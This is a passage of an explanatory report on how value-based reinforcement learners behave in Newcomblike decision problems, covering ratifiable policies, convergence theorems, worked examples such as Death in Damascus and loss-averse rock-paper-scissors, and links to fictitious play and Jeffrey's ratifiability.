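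It is unclear how common such exploitation is. Chung and colleagues analysed 7,636 lane changes from the same Waymo recordings and found that individual and joint interests conflicted for only about 4% of the vehicles changing lanes and 11% of the vehicles they moved in front of. In their simulations, repeated lane changes led to more cooperation, whatever the share of automated cars. They present their work mainly as a method and warn that the recordings contain inaccuracies. These inaccuracies could also affect the measured gaps.

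Waymo has since changed how its cars drive. A manager told the Wall Street Journal that the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). The stated reason was that passive cars disrupt traffic, not that people were exploiting them. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomb-like, since most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions rather than its policy.

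### Strongly and weakly ratifiable policies

Let q_π(a | s) be the value of action a in state s under the policy π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, each action it takes with positive probability has the highest value of q_π there. In symbols, the condition is

{a : π(a | s) > 0} ⊆ argmax q_π(a | s)

where the maximum runs over all the actions in A. This is close to Jeffrey's idea of a decision that still looks best once the agent has made it. The policy plays the part of the decision, and the action drawn from it plays the part of the act. Philosophers often need assumptions about causation to separate the two, but in an NDP they are already separate inputs to the reward function. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must choose ratifiable options, but the condition is useful here because it describes where learners can settle.

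In the numerical Newcomb's problem, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing for every probability p of one-boxing, so any policy that sometimes one-boxes takes an inferior action. The only strongly ratifiable policy is therefore to always two-box (p = 0). This is also the worst policy, since a policy's expected payoff is 5 + 5p.

The predictor's accuracy doesn't change this result. If the noisy policy predictor of Aryal and colleagues forecasts one-boxing with probability f, one-boxing pays 10f and two-boxing pays 5 + 10f. Two-boxing always pays 5 more, so p = 0 is the only strongly ratifiable policy. The optimal policy does depend on accuracy. At 90%, always one-boxing earns 9 and always two-boxing earns 6, just as with an action predictor of that accuracy. A value-based learner facing the action predictor learns to one-box and earns 9, but with the policy predictor the only strongly ratifiable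 policy earns 6.

A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes in a state have the same q_π value. Unlike strong ratifiability, this condition doesn't apply to actions the policy never takes. Every deterministic policy meets it, because such a policy takes only one action in each state. Always one-boxing is therefore weakly ratifiable, even though two-boxing would yield 15 instead of 10. Policies that mix one-boxing and two-boxing are not weakly ratifiable, because the two actions' values always differ by 5.

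### Why the learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

The main theorem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Theorem 2, applies to any learner that meets two conditions:

- It is greedy in the limit: the probability that it takes an action whose estimated value is more than a tiny amount below the highest estimate shrinks to zero.
- Its estimates are accurate in the limit: if its policy converges to some policy π∞, its estimates Q converge to the true values of q under π∞.

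If the policy of such a learner converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the policy converges to π∞. By the second condition, Q converges to the values of q under π∞.
2. Take any action a′ that is worse than the best action in some state by an amount δ when the learner follows π∞.
3. After enough rounds, every estimate in that state is within δ/4 of its true value. The estimate for a′ is then at least δ/2 below the highest estimate, and it stays below.
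4. By the first condition, the probability of taking a′ shrinks to zero. So π∞ never takes a′.

To apply this to Newcomb's problem, suppose the learner's probability of one-boxing approached 1. The opaque box would then almost always be full, so one-boxing would pay close to 10 on average, and the learner's rare experiments with two-boxing would pay close to 15. The learner's estimates would eventually reflect this difference, and it would switch to two-boxing, which contradicts the supposition. The probability can't converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1 either, because two-boxing would still pay 5 more on average.

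The argument doesn't show that the learner then settles on two-boxing, or on any policy. Once it two-boxes regularly, the opaque box is usually empty, so the learner's estimate of two-boxing's value falls, possibly below an old estimate for one-boxing.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that learning from past rewards leads to EDT. While the policy stays fixed, the learner samples its action independently of the prediction, as in a randomised experiment. The average reward in rounds where it takes action a, E[R | a], therefore equals the causal quantity E[R | do(a)], and both are higher for two-boxing. The million-dollar advantage of one-boxers appears only when comparing different policies, and the learner does not record rewards separately for each policy.

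### What the two conditions require

Accurate estimates require continued exploration. A learner can explore forever and still be greedy in the limit if its exploration rate shrinks to zero slowly enough. With ε = 1/t in round t, an ε-greedy learner explores infinitely often, but only about 14 times on average in the first million rounds. With ε = 1/t², it explores fewer than two times on average over an unlimited number of rounds.

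The learning rates also matter. In a continuous NDP, the rewards settle as the policy settles, but the early rewards came from different policies, so their influence on the estimates has to fade. A standard condition is that the learning rates for each action have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets new evidence outweigh any old error, and the finite sum makes random fluctuations shrink to zero. A rate of 1/n on the nth trial meets both requirements, but a constant rate, like that of the SARSA learner in the underwater repair experiment, fails the second.

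Bell and colleagues prove that the estimates of Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA are accurate in the limit, given suitable exploration and learning rates. Expected SARSA is a variant of SARSA that uses the average value of the possible next actions. The proofs cover learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action. The theorem also applies to a learner that approximates its values with a neural network if the approximation converges to the true values, which the proofs do not guarantee.

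A learner that never becomes greedy can settle on a different policy. Suppose a softmax learner keeps its temperature fixed at 5 in Newcomb's problem. Once its estimates are accurate, its estimate for two-boxing is 5 higher than its estimate for one-boxing, so it one-boxes about 27% of the time and earns about 6.3 per round. Lowering the temperature makes the learner follow its estimates more closely, which reduces its earnings in this problem. At a temperature of 1, it one-boxes less than 1% of the time and earns about 5.03. An agent that tossed a fair coin and learned nothing would earn 7.5.

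### When exploration stops

Theorem 5 covers learners whose estimates are accurate only for the actions they try infinitely often. If such a learner is still greedy in the limit and its policy converges, the limiting policy is weakly ratifiable. The proof is the same as before, but the comparison covers only the actions the learner keeps taking, so the theorem does not rule out convergence to one-boxing.

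For example, suppose the learner chooses its action by tossing a fair coin in each of the first two rounds, and happens to try each action once. In both rounds p is 0.5, so the opaque box has an even chance of being full. After that, the learner always takes the action with the higher average reward.

If the box was empty when the learner tried one-boxing, its estimate for one-boxing is 0 and it will two-box forever. If the box was full, that estimate is 10, and the estimate for two-boxing is either 5 or 15. If it is 5, the learner starts one-boxing immediately, the predictor fills the box every time, and the estimate for one-boxing stays at 10. If it is 15, the learner two-boxes first, but the predictor now leaves the box empty, so the learner gets only 5 each time. The first reward of 5 lowers the average for two-boxing to 10, and the learner may switch at this tie. If it doesn't, a second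 reward of 5 lowers the average to 8.33 and the learner switches. After switching, it one-boxes forever.

This learner has an even chance of settling on the optimal policy, which a learner that kept exploring could not do. Stopping exploration early is still a poor general remedy. The learner one-boxes because its record of two-boxing is out of date or unlucky, and in an ordinary bandit the same rule would often leave it with an inferior action.

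### Why there is always a ratifiable policy

Theorem 3 shows that every continuous NDP has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, without which Theorem 2 would be of little use. If we fix the rewards and transitions as they are under a policy π, the NDP becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Let φ(π) be the set of policies that are optimal in that process. The policy π is strongly ratifiable if π ∈ φ(π).

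Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. The set of all policies is closed, bounded and convex (any mixture of two policies is also a policy). Each set φ(π) is convex, and it contains at least one policy because every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy. Continuity ensures that φ does not jump past a fixed point.

In Newcomb's problem, φ contains only two-boxing for every p, so the fixed point is p = 0. In Death in Damascus, let d be the probability that the policy stays in Damascus. The best response to Death's plans is to leave if d is above one half and to stay if it is below. At exactly one half, every policy is equally good in the frozen environment, so the even mixture is a fixed point. It is also the optimal policy.

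*A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) applies the same theorem to decisions in the philosophical sense, and shows why continuity matters with an example. A predictor puts $1,000 in a red box or a blue box, and the agent picks one. If the predictor foresees a definite choice, it puts the money in the other box. If it foresees that the agent will randomise, with any probabilities, it puts the money in the red box.

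No policy is ratifiable here. An agent that randomises would do better to take the red box every time, but once it does so the money is in the blue box. There is no optimal policy either. Taking red with probability 0.99 earns $990 on average and taking it with probability 0.999 earns $999, but taking it with certainty earns nothing.

The difficulty disappears if the predictor has to sample. Suppose it runs the agent's program ten times and treats the agent as randomising if it sees both colours. If the agent takes red with probability x, the money is in the blue box with probability x¹⁰, which changes smoothly with x. The two boxes are equally good when x¹⁰ = 1/2, so x ≈ 0.933 is ratifiable. However, this policy earns only $500 on average, while taking red with probability 0.8 earns about $736.

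### Good, bad and terrible ratifiable policies

Some problems have several ratifiable policies, some much better than others. In Bell and colleagues' coordination game, two players each choose a or b. Each player receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if their choices differ. The learner's opponent samples its action from the learner's own policy, independently of the learner's action, as a second copy of the same program might.

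Let x be the probability of choosing a. Then q is 2x for a and 1 − x for b, and the policy's expected reward is 2x² + (1 − x)².

| Ratifiable policy | Value of a | Value of b | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always b (x = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed (x = 1/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always a (x = 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first and last policies take only the better action, and the mixed policy makes both actions equally good. All three are strongly ratifiable, so Theorem 2 allows any of them as a limit. But the mixed policy is the worst of all policies, since 2x² + (1 − x)² is lowest at x = 1/3. A learner is unlikely to stay there, because if x rises slightly above 1/3, a becomes the better action and the learner has reason to choose it more often. If x falls slightly below 1/3, the same happens with b. Which of the two better policies the learner reaches can depend on its early experience.

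The optimal policy may not even be weakly ratifiable. In another example from the same paper, the expected rewards for the two actions are

- R(a₁, π) = 1 − 100(x − 1/2)²
- R(a₂, π) = −100(x − 1/2)²

where x is now the probability of a₁. The environment penalises any departure from an even mixture, and a₁ is always better than a₂ by 1. The policy as a whole earns x − 100(x − 1/2)², which is highest when 1 − 200(x − 1/2) = 0. The optimum is therefore x = 101/200, or 0.505, and it earns about 0.50.

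This policy takes both actions although one is better by 1, so it fails even the weak condition. Neither a learner that explores forever nor one that stops exploring can settle on it. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take a₁, which earns −24. Always taking the better action therefore turns a small gain into a large loss in this problem, whereas the ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem still earns half of the maximum.

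### Games

Suppose a learner plays a symmetric game, such as the coordination game, against an opponent who follows the same policy π. Then q_π(a) is the payoff for playing a against π. The policy is ratifiable exactly when (π, π) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both conditions require that no action does better against π than the actions π already uses.

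The numerical Newcomb's problem is a game of this kind. A predictor who fills the opaque box with probability p acts like an opponent who cooperates with probability p in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One-boxing corresponds to cooperation and pays 10 or 0, depending on whether the box is full, while two-boxing corresponds to defection and pays 15 or 5. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which pays each player 5. If both players must follow the same policy, they do best by always cooperating, which pays each player 10.

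In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a ratifiable policy is optimal against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best response to it. Because the policy is ratifiable, it is also a best response to the opponent's reply, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game is a maximin strategy, meaning that it gives the highest payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. Bell and colleagues note that some value-based learners find the optimal policy in rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability, against an opponent who knows their policy.

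The converse doesn't always hold. Against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, all replies are equally good, so the opponent might always play rock. Paper would then be the best action, so the even mixture would not be ratifiable, even though it is a maximin strategy. Such an opponent switches abruptly as the policy changes, so the guarantee for continuous NDPs does not apply.

NDPs are also more general than games in which the other players respond optimally, because the environment can react to the policy in any way. This makes them useful for modelling people, who don't always respond optimally. In the bridge experiment by Cooper and colleagues, going first out of turn gained a participant roughly 2 cents, but the retaliation cost about 8 cents in the next round. Of the 31 people who had exploited the retaliating car, 17 still did so again.

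### Why Bellman's equation fails

Standard reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's optimality equation. It states that the value V(s) of a state under an optimal policy is

V(s) = max E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions available in s. An optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process therefore always takes an action that is best by its own values. This is the equation behind the maximum in the Q-learning rule.

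The numerical Newcomb's problem has no later states, so the equation requires the policy's average reward to equal the higher of the two action values. Always one-boxing earns 10, but the higher action value under that policy is 15, so the optimal policy does not satisfy the equation. Always two-boxing earns 5, and the action values under it are 0 and 5, so the worst policy does satisfy it. The equation treats the rewards as fixed when the action changes, but an agent that changes its action every time has changed its policy, and the predictor's response changes the rewards.

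With several states, the policy in one state can also affect the rewards in another. For example, a car might make some trips in town and others on a motorway. Driving aggressively in town raises its reward by 1 on each town trip, but the resulting reputation lowers its reward by 3 on each motorway trip. Aggressive driving always has the higher action value in town, so the ratifiable policy is to drive aggressively there. But if more than a quarter of the trips are on the motorway, the car would get more reward overall by driving gently in town. The optimal policy therefore depends on how often the car starts in each state, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process.

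## Does the learner always settle on a policy?

In some problems, a value-based learner never reaches a ratifiable policy and keeps changing its behaviour forever, even though every continuous NDP has such a policy. Death in Damascus is the simplest example.

### Always in the wrong city

Survival is again worth 10, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the learner's policy assigns to that city. As before, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin. An ε-greedy learner can't do this, because with probability 1 − ε it goes to whichever city has the higher estimated value.

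Suppose the favourite is Damascus and ε is 0.01. Death goes to Damascus 99% of the time, so the average reward is 0.1 for staying and 9.9 for leaving. The estimate for Damascus falls and occasional trips to Aleppo raise its estimate, until Aleppo becomes the favourite. Death then usually goes to Aleppo, and the same thing happens in reverse. Bell and colleagues conclude that an ε-greedy learner that explores infinitely often cannot converge to any policy here.

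The learner also earns very little. Death predicts its current policy, so the learner gains nothing by varying its choices slowly. That policy is nearly deterministic at any moment, so the learner survives only about 2% of the time, even if it visits the two cities equally often in the long run. Someone who tosses a coin every day also visits them equally often, but survives half the time.

Bell and colleagues also use an asymmetric version, in which the reward for meeting Death in Aleppo is 5 instead of 0. If the policy goes to Aleppo with probability y, the expected reward is 10y for Damascus and 5y + 10(1 − y), or 10 − 5y, for Aleppo. The policy's expected reward is therefore y(10 − 5y) + (1 − y)10y, which simplifies to 20y − 15y².

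| Probability of Aleppo, y | Damascus pays | Aleppo pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The two cities have the same expected payoff only at y = 2/3, so this is the only ratifiable policy. It is also optimal, because the overall expected payoff, 20y − 15y², is highest where 20 − 30y = 0, with a maximum of 20/3. An agent that knows the payoffs and compares whole policies, like the one Aryal and colleagues built, finds the optimum in both versions. A learner that estimates action values has to find it by trial and error.

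### Cooling slowly enough

A softmax learner can mix its actions in any proportion if their estimated values are close enough. For it to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3 at temperature τ, its estimate for Aleppo must be about 0.69τ higher than its estimate for Damascus. In the asymmetric problem, this mixture corrects itself. If the learner goes to Aleppo too often, Damascus starts to give higher rewards, the estimates move closer together, and the learner goes to Aleppo less often.

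Bell and colleagues tested this with a temperature of n^(−α) at step n, so a larger α means faster cooling. They counted a run as converged if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. That estimate should be about 6.67 for a learner following the ratifiable policy and about 5 for one that always goes to Aleppo. They ran 20,000 simulations for every α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for every multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55.

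The learner reliably converged when the temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues ran extra simulations to examine a kink at α = 0.5 in the graph of the proportion of successful runs. The kink appeared every time, but they don't explain it. It may be connected to the random error in a sample average, which also shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5).

Fast cooling causes failures because the learner can in effect stop exploring while its estimates are still wrong. After ten steps, the temperature is 0.50 for a slow-cooling learner (α = 0.3) and 0.10 for a fast-cooling one (α = 1). If bad luck has made the estimate for Damascus lower than the estimate for Aleppo by 2, the slow-cooling learner has a 1.8% chance of trying Damascus on the next step. The fast-cooling learner has a chance of about two in a billion, so it may go to Aleppo for ever and earn 5.

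The convergence test is fairly loose, since it checks one estimate at one moment and not whether the policy has stopped changing. Bell and colleagues also say that convergence was often slow for such simple problems.

### A ratifiable policy that learners move away from

Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to have a single ratifiable policy that a softmax learner cannot settle on. It has three actions, arranged in a circle so that a₁ follows a₃, and their expected rewards are

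R(aᵢ, π) = π(aᵢ₊₁) + 4 · 13³ · π(aᵢ) · B(π)

If all three probabilities are at least 1/4, B(π) is the product of the three amounts by which they exceed 1/4. Otherwise B(π) is zero.

Taking each action with probability 1/3 is the only ratifiable policy. It is ratifiable because all three actions then have the same payoff, about 2.03. If B(π) is zero, each action's payoff is the probability of the next action, so the payoffs are equal only when the probabilities are. If B(π) is positive, the second term is larger for actions that are already more common, so at least two actions have different payoffs whenever the probabilities are unequal.

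The second term also makes the even mixture unstable. Suppose the temperature is 0.01 and the estimate for a₁ is 0.001 higher than the other two. The learner then takes a₁ with probability 0.356 and each of the others with probability 0.322. Under this policy, a₁ yields 2.04, a₂ yields 1.88 and a₃ yields 1.91. An estimated lead of 0.001 produces a real lead of at least 0.13, so the learner's next experiences will tend to push the estimates further apart.

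Theorem 6 builds on this to show that a learner's policy converges with probability zero under three conditions. The learner must explore infinitely often, and it must use the same learning rate for all actions at any given step. Also, if the policy approaches a mixture, differences in probability between actions must become infinitely large relative to differences in their estimated values. Softmax meets this last condition when its temperature falls to zero.

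The proof first uses Theorem 2 to rule out every limit except the even mixture. It then tracks the sum of the differences between the three estimates. This sum would have to shrink to zero for the policy to approach the even mixture, but near that policy it grows on average. The rewards are random in a way that prevents exact ties, so the estimates can't stay equal either.

The theorem as stated does not cover a learner that keeps a separate sample average for each action, because its learning rates depend on how often it has tried each one. For the learners that the theorem does cover, the instability lowers the payoff. Whenever one of the three probabilities is 1/4 or less, the policy earns at most 1/3, compared with 2.03 for the even mixture.

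### Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

The Repellor Problem is artificial, but Bell and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in a much simpler game. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent samples its move from the learner's own policy.

Here too the even mixture is the only ratifiable policy. If the learner always played rock, for example, its opponent would always play rock too, and paper would win every time. But always playing rock earns 0, while the even mixture earns −3. When the two players' moves differ, the learner is as likely to lose 10 as to win 1, for an average of −4.5. The best policies therefore always play a single move, so that the opponent's move never differs from the learner's, and the even mixture is the worst policy.

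Bell and colleagues conjecture that a slow-cooling softmax learner does not converge in this game. Their evidence is five simulated runs with sample averages and a temperature of 1/log t, in which the probability of playing rock did not settle.

They also ran an ε-greedy learner five times with ε fixed at 0.01. When the learner favours rock, paper wins nearly every time the learner tries it, so the learner eventually switches to paper. It later switches to scissors for the same reason, and then back to rock. Each phase lasts longer than the last, because the averages include more past rounds and so take longer to change. Bell and colleagues believe that even the long-run proportion of rounds in which this learner plays rock never converges.

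The learner does better in this game by not converging. With ε = 0.01, it plays the action it currently favours 99% of the time, so its move seldom differs from its opponent's. It therefore loses only about 0.09 per round, whereas it would lose 3 per round with the only policy it could settle on.

### Fictitious play and Shapley's cycle

Game theorists found similar cycling decades earlier in fictitious play, where each player expects the opponent's future moves to resemble their past ones and chooses the best response to the record so far. If fictitious play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, much as a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy.

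The record of past play is guaranteed to converge in two-player zero-sum games and, apart from degenerate cases, in games with two actions per player, though the players may still make a definite choice in every round. If there are many equilibria, the record may not settle on a single one. Moon (2026) describes zero-sum games in which it approaches the set of equilibria without converging to any of them.

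*Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) showed that fictitious play can fail to converge when each player has three actions. In the paper's simplest example, each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. The first player earns 1 if the numbers match, and the second earns 1 by choosing 3 against 1, 1 against 2 or 2 against 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with equal probability.

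Suppose both players begin with 1. The second player eventually switches to 3, the first follows, the second moves on to 2, and so on through six pairs of choices before both return to 1. Each pair lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest pair always makes up a large share of the whole record, and the proportions keep oscillating. Shapley thought that a game needs elements of both coordination and competition for this to happen.

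Whether play settles can depend on where it starts. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, reports that play reached equilibrium about a third of the time in one such game when the players began with random mixed strategies. However, cycling does not require one exact starting point. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that cycles like Shapley's, which no player can leave by making an improving move, are always stable under a continuous-time version of these dynamics.

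In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, phases can keep growing without preventing convergence. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gives the sequence as one round of the first move, three of the second, five of the third, seven of the first, and so on. Each phase is only two rounds longer than the last, so successive phases make up a smaller and smaller share of the rounds played so far, and the proportion of each move approaches one third.

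Raising the penalty for losing changes this. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) studies a class of games that includes loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. When draws are worth 0, the fully mixed equilibrium in these games is unstable if its payoff is negative. In this game its payoff is −3, so under fictitious play the proportions of moves in the record approach a cycle from almost every starting point and never converge.

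Their description of the cycle also implies how fast the phases grow. At each switch, the old and new moves both have an expected payoff of exactly 0 against the record. When a player is about to switch from rock to paper, the record must therefore contain ten times as much rock as scissors and ten times as much scissors as paper. This makes each phase about ten times as long as the one before.

This result supports the conjecture about ε-greedy learners but does not prove it. A player in fictitious play knows the payoffs, so it can work out what every move would have earned against its opponent's past moves. A value-based learner sees only the rewards for the moves it makes, and most of its experience of paper comes from periods when its opponent was also playing paper.

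Benaïm and colleagues also show that weighting recent rounds more heavily can make the long-run proportions converge while the players keep cycling, because the phases stop growing and so average out. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the proportions would be one third each, as at the equilibrium. Judging by these averages alone, the players would seem to have settled on the equilibrium, but their average payoff would be close to 0 instead of the equilibrium payoff of −3.

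The averages do not always match the equilibrium. In one four-action game from the same paper, players choose the fourth action 85% of the time at the only equilibrium but almost never in the cycle.

### Which long-run frequencies are possible?

Three further theorems from Bell and colleagues cover learners whose policies may never converge but which take each action with a stable long-run frequency. The theorems apply to bandits and to learners such as ε-greedy ones whose exploration fades to zero, so the learner spends almost all its time on nearly deterministic policies. The important quantity is qₐ(b), the average payoff of action b when the policy is to take action a every time.

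Theorem 7 states that all actions with a positive long-run frequency have the same qₐ(a), which is the value of an action when the learner always takes it. Nearly every trial of a frequent action happens while it is the favourite, so its estimate approaches qₐ(a). If two of these values differed, the action with the lower estimate could not keep becoming the favourite.

Theorem 8 covers cases where two or more actions have positive frequencies. For each such action a, another action must give at least as much reward while the learner is taking a. Otherwise the learner would eventually settle on a permanently.

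Theorem 9 gives a condition for an action b to have a long-run frequency of zero even though the learner tries it infinitely often. Let U be the common value from Theorem 7. If nearly all the exploratory trials of b take place while one of the frequent actions is the favourite, then at least one of these must hold:

- b pays no more than U while some frequent action is the favourite.
- b would pay less than U if the learner took it all the time.

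If neither holds, the learner's average for b ends up above U, and b does not remain rare.

All three theorems give necessary conditions, so they can rule out a set of frequencies but can't show that a learner will reach any particular set. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, Theorem 9 rules out playing rock almost all the time. Paper gives a reward of 1 while rock is the favourite, and always playing paper would give 0, which is no worse than always playing rock. None of the theorems rules out playing each move a third of the time, so they do not settle the conjecture.

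Theorems 7 and 9 are more informative about asymmetric Death in Damascus. Always going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 and always staying in Damascus gives 0, so by Theorem 7 the learner can't choose both cities with positive frequency. Theorem 9 rules out nearly always staying in Damascus, because Aleppo gives 10 when the learner favours Damascus and 5 when it favours Aleppo. That leaves only going to Aleppo almost all the time, which earns about 5. A softmax learner whose temperature falls slowly enough earns 6.67.

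### One-boxing without settling on it

Bell and colleagues do not apply these theorems to Newcomb's problem. The calculation below is original to this report. It covers the version with boxes of 5 and 10, and an ε-greedy learner that uses sample averages and explores infinitely often while ε falls to zero.

Suppose one-boxing is the favourite, with an estimate of 9.9. The learner has two-boxed 19 times, for an average of 9.8, and explores by two-boxing once more. The opaque box is almost certainly full, so the learner receives 15. Its average for two-boxing rises to 10.06, which makes two-boxing the favourite. The predictor therefore almost always leaves the opaque box empty, and the learner receives 5 the next time it two-boxes. The average falls to 9.82, and the learner goes back to one-boxing.

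This pattern can repeat forever. The estimate for one-boxing approaches 10. The average for two-boxing stays near 10 only if each exploratory reward of 15 is balanced by about one reward of 5 from a round in which two-boxing was the favourite. The learner therefore two-boxes about twice as often as it explores. Since exploration becomes rarer over time, the long-run frequency of one-boxing is 1 and the average reward approaches 10, the most any policy can earn.

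The policy itself does not converge. The probability of one-boxing is close to 1 most of the time but keeps dropping to nearly 0 for a round or two, which is consistent with Theorem 2.

The learner can, however, settle on two-boxing. If it initially favours two-boxing and its estimate for one-boxing is below 5, two-boxing keeps paying about 5. The rare experiments with one-boxing pay almost nothing, so the learner has no reason to switch. The same algorithm can therefore earn 10 or 5 per round, depending on its early experience.

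Theorems 7 and 9 permit either one-boxing or two-boxing to be the frequent action. Always one-boxing gives a reward of 10 and always two-boxing gives 5, so by Theorem 7 only one of the actions can have a positive frequency. If that action is one-boxing, U is 10. Two-boxing then fails the first condition of Theorem 9, because it gives 15 while one-boxing is the favourite, but it meets the second, because always two-boxing would give only 5. If the frequent action is two-boxing, U is 5, and one-boxing meets the first condition because it gives 0 while two-boxing is the favourite.

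A similar calculation works for a fixed exploration rate, where the theorems do not apply. Let P be the overall share of rounds in which the learner one-boxes. Whichever action is the favourite, the learner one-boxes and finds the opaque box empty with probability ε(1 − ε), and two-boxes when it is full with the same probability. The long-run averages are therefore

- one-boxing: 10 − 10ε(1 − ε)/P
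- two-boxing: 5 + 10ε(1 − ε)/(1 − P)

One-boxing and two-boxing have the same average payoff when P(1 − P) = 2ε(1 − ε). The larger solution for P is stable because two-boxing has the higher average payoff if the learner one-boxes more often than this, and one-boxing does if the learner one-boxes slightly less often.

| Exploration rate, ε | Share of one-boxing, P | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 9.90 |
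| 0.05 | 89.4% | 9.47 |
| 0.10 | 76.5% | 8.82 |
| 0.15 | 15.0% | 5.75 |

The last row differs because the equation has no solution when ε is above about 0.146. Two-boxing then always has the higher average in the long run, and the learner one-boxes only when it explores. Two-boxing can also keep the higher average at lower values of ε. When ε is 0.10, for example, it does so if the share of one-boxing falls below 23.5%.

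These averages explain how the learner can favour one-boxing even though two-boxing pays 5 more under every fixed policy. Each average combines rounds from periods when the learner favoured different actions. Most one-boxing happens while one-boxing is the favourite and the opaque box is usually full, whereas much of the two-boxing happens while the box is usually empty. With a policy predictor, action and prediction are uncorrelated under any single policy, but the learner's changes of policy make them correlated across rounds.

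Because the calculation replaces random rewards with their averages, it does not prove that the frequencies converge with probability 1. It also does not show how likely the learner is to end up mostly one-boxing. That outcome probably depends on the early rounds, which are affected by the initial estimates, how ε falls, and luck.

Research on pricing algorithms provides some independent support for the mechanism. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza simulated pairs of ε-greedy Q-learners with optimistic starting estimates in a Prisoner's Dilemma, running 100 simulations for each of several payoff settings. Defection always had the higher payoff, whatever the other player did, yet the learners cooperated much of the time when joint cooperation was valuable enough. When they switched to defection, its estimated value fell almost immediately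 and they returned to cooperating. These learners have no memory of past moves, so they couldn't have been punishing each other.

Each learner in that study faced another learner, not a predictor of its policy, so the cooperation depended on both learners switching at about the same time. As in the Newcomb calculation, too much exploration prevents the effect. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that the alternation between cooperation and defection disappears once ε exceeds a threshold, which is higher when cooperation is more valuable.

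## Is a ratifiable choice a rational one?

A value-based learner that keeps exploring and settles on a policy in Newcomb's problem earns 5 when it could have earned 10, because always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Whether this makes the learner irrational depends on how good a standard ratifiability is. Jeffrey proposed it in 1983 and later gave it up. Critics have described problems in which no option is ratifiable, and others in which the ratifiable option looks like a poor choice.

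### Deciding on an act and performing it

Jeffrey wanted his evidential decision theory to do without causal notions, but he also came to accept two-boxing as the right answer to Newcomb's problem. To reconcile the two, he separated a decision from the act it selects. Someone who has decided to take one box might still take both, through a slip or a late change of mind. If the predictor foresaw the decision, the act gives no further evidence about the opaque box once the agent has decided. The agent should therefore compare the acts using the probabilities it would have after deciding. A decision is ratifiable if the act it selects is still the best one under those probabilities.

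Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives the idea a precise form. Let K range over the possible states of the world that the agent cannot influence, such as the opaque box being full. The expected utility of an act B, on the supposition that the agent chooses A, is

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) u(B, K)

The act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. With boxes of 5 and 10 and an action predictor that is right 90% of the time, the values are:

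| | Supposing the agent one-boxes | Supposing the agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one-boxing | 9 | 1 |
| Value of two-boxing | 14 | 6 |

EDT evaluates each act assuming the agent chooses it, so it compares 9 with 6 and recommends one-boxing. The ratifiability test compares the two values within a column. Two-boxing is higher by 5 in both columns, so it is the only ratifiable act. Jeffrey hoped that an evidential agent who made only ratifiable decisions would reach the same answers as CDT.

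The plan fails if the act and the state are still correlated after the decision. Skyrms mentions the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone. If the clones are alike even in how they fail to carry out their decisions, a clone that has decided to cooperate gets further evidence about the other from actually cooperating, and may ratify a choice that CDT rejects. It is also doubtful that the test avoids causal notions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Joyce argued in 2007 that the motivation for the test appeals to causal relations. Applying the formula also requires first judging which facts the agent cannot influence.

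Jeffrey later conceded, in a chapter called *Decision*, that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases". By then he had concluded that Newcomb's problem is not a genuine decision problem, because the story fixes the agent's probability of its own choice. Suppose the agent believes that the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and that 90% of two-boxing forecasts come true. By Bayes' theorem, its probability of two-boxing must then be one half. It cannot become more confident of either choice without giving up one of these beliefs. Jeffrey compares the problem to Escher's endless staircase, which is impossible as a whole even though each step looks right.

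This argument does not apply to repeated play. A learner facing a 90% accurate action predictor can one-box more often over time. As it does, the share of two-boxing forecasts that come true falls, but the predictor's accuracy for each action stays the same. In his chapter, Jeffrey treats this kind of constancy as the sign that someone regards one thing as causing another, so by his standard the learner's records look just as they would if its actions filled the box.

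### Ratifiability in causal decision theory

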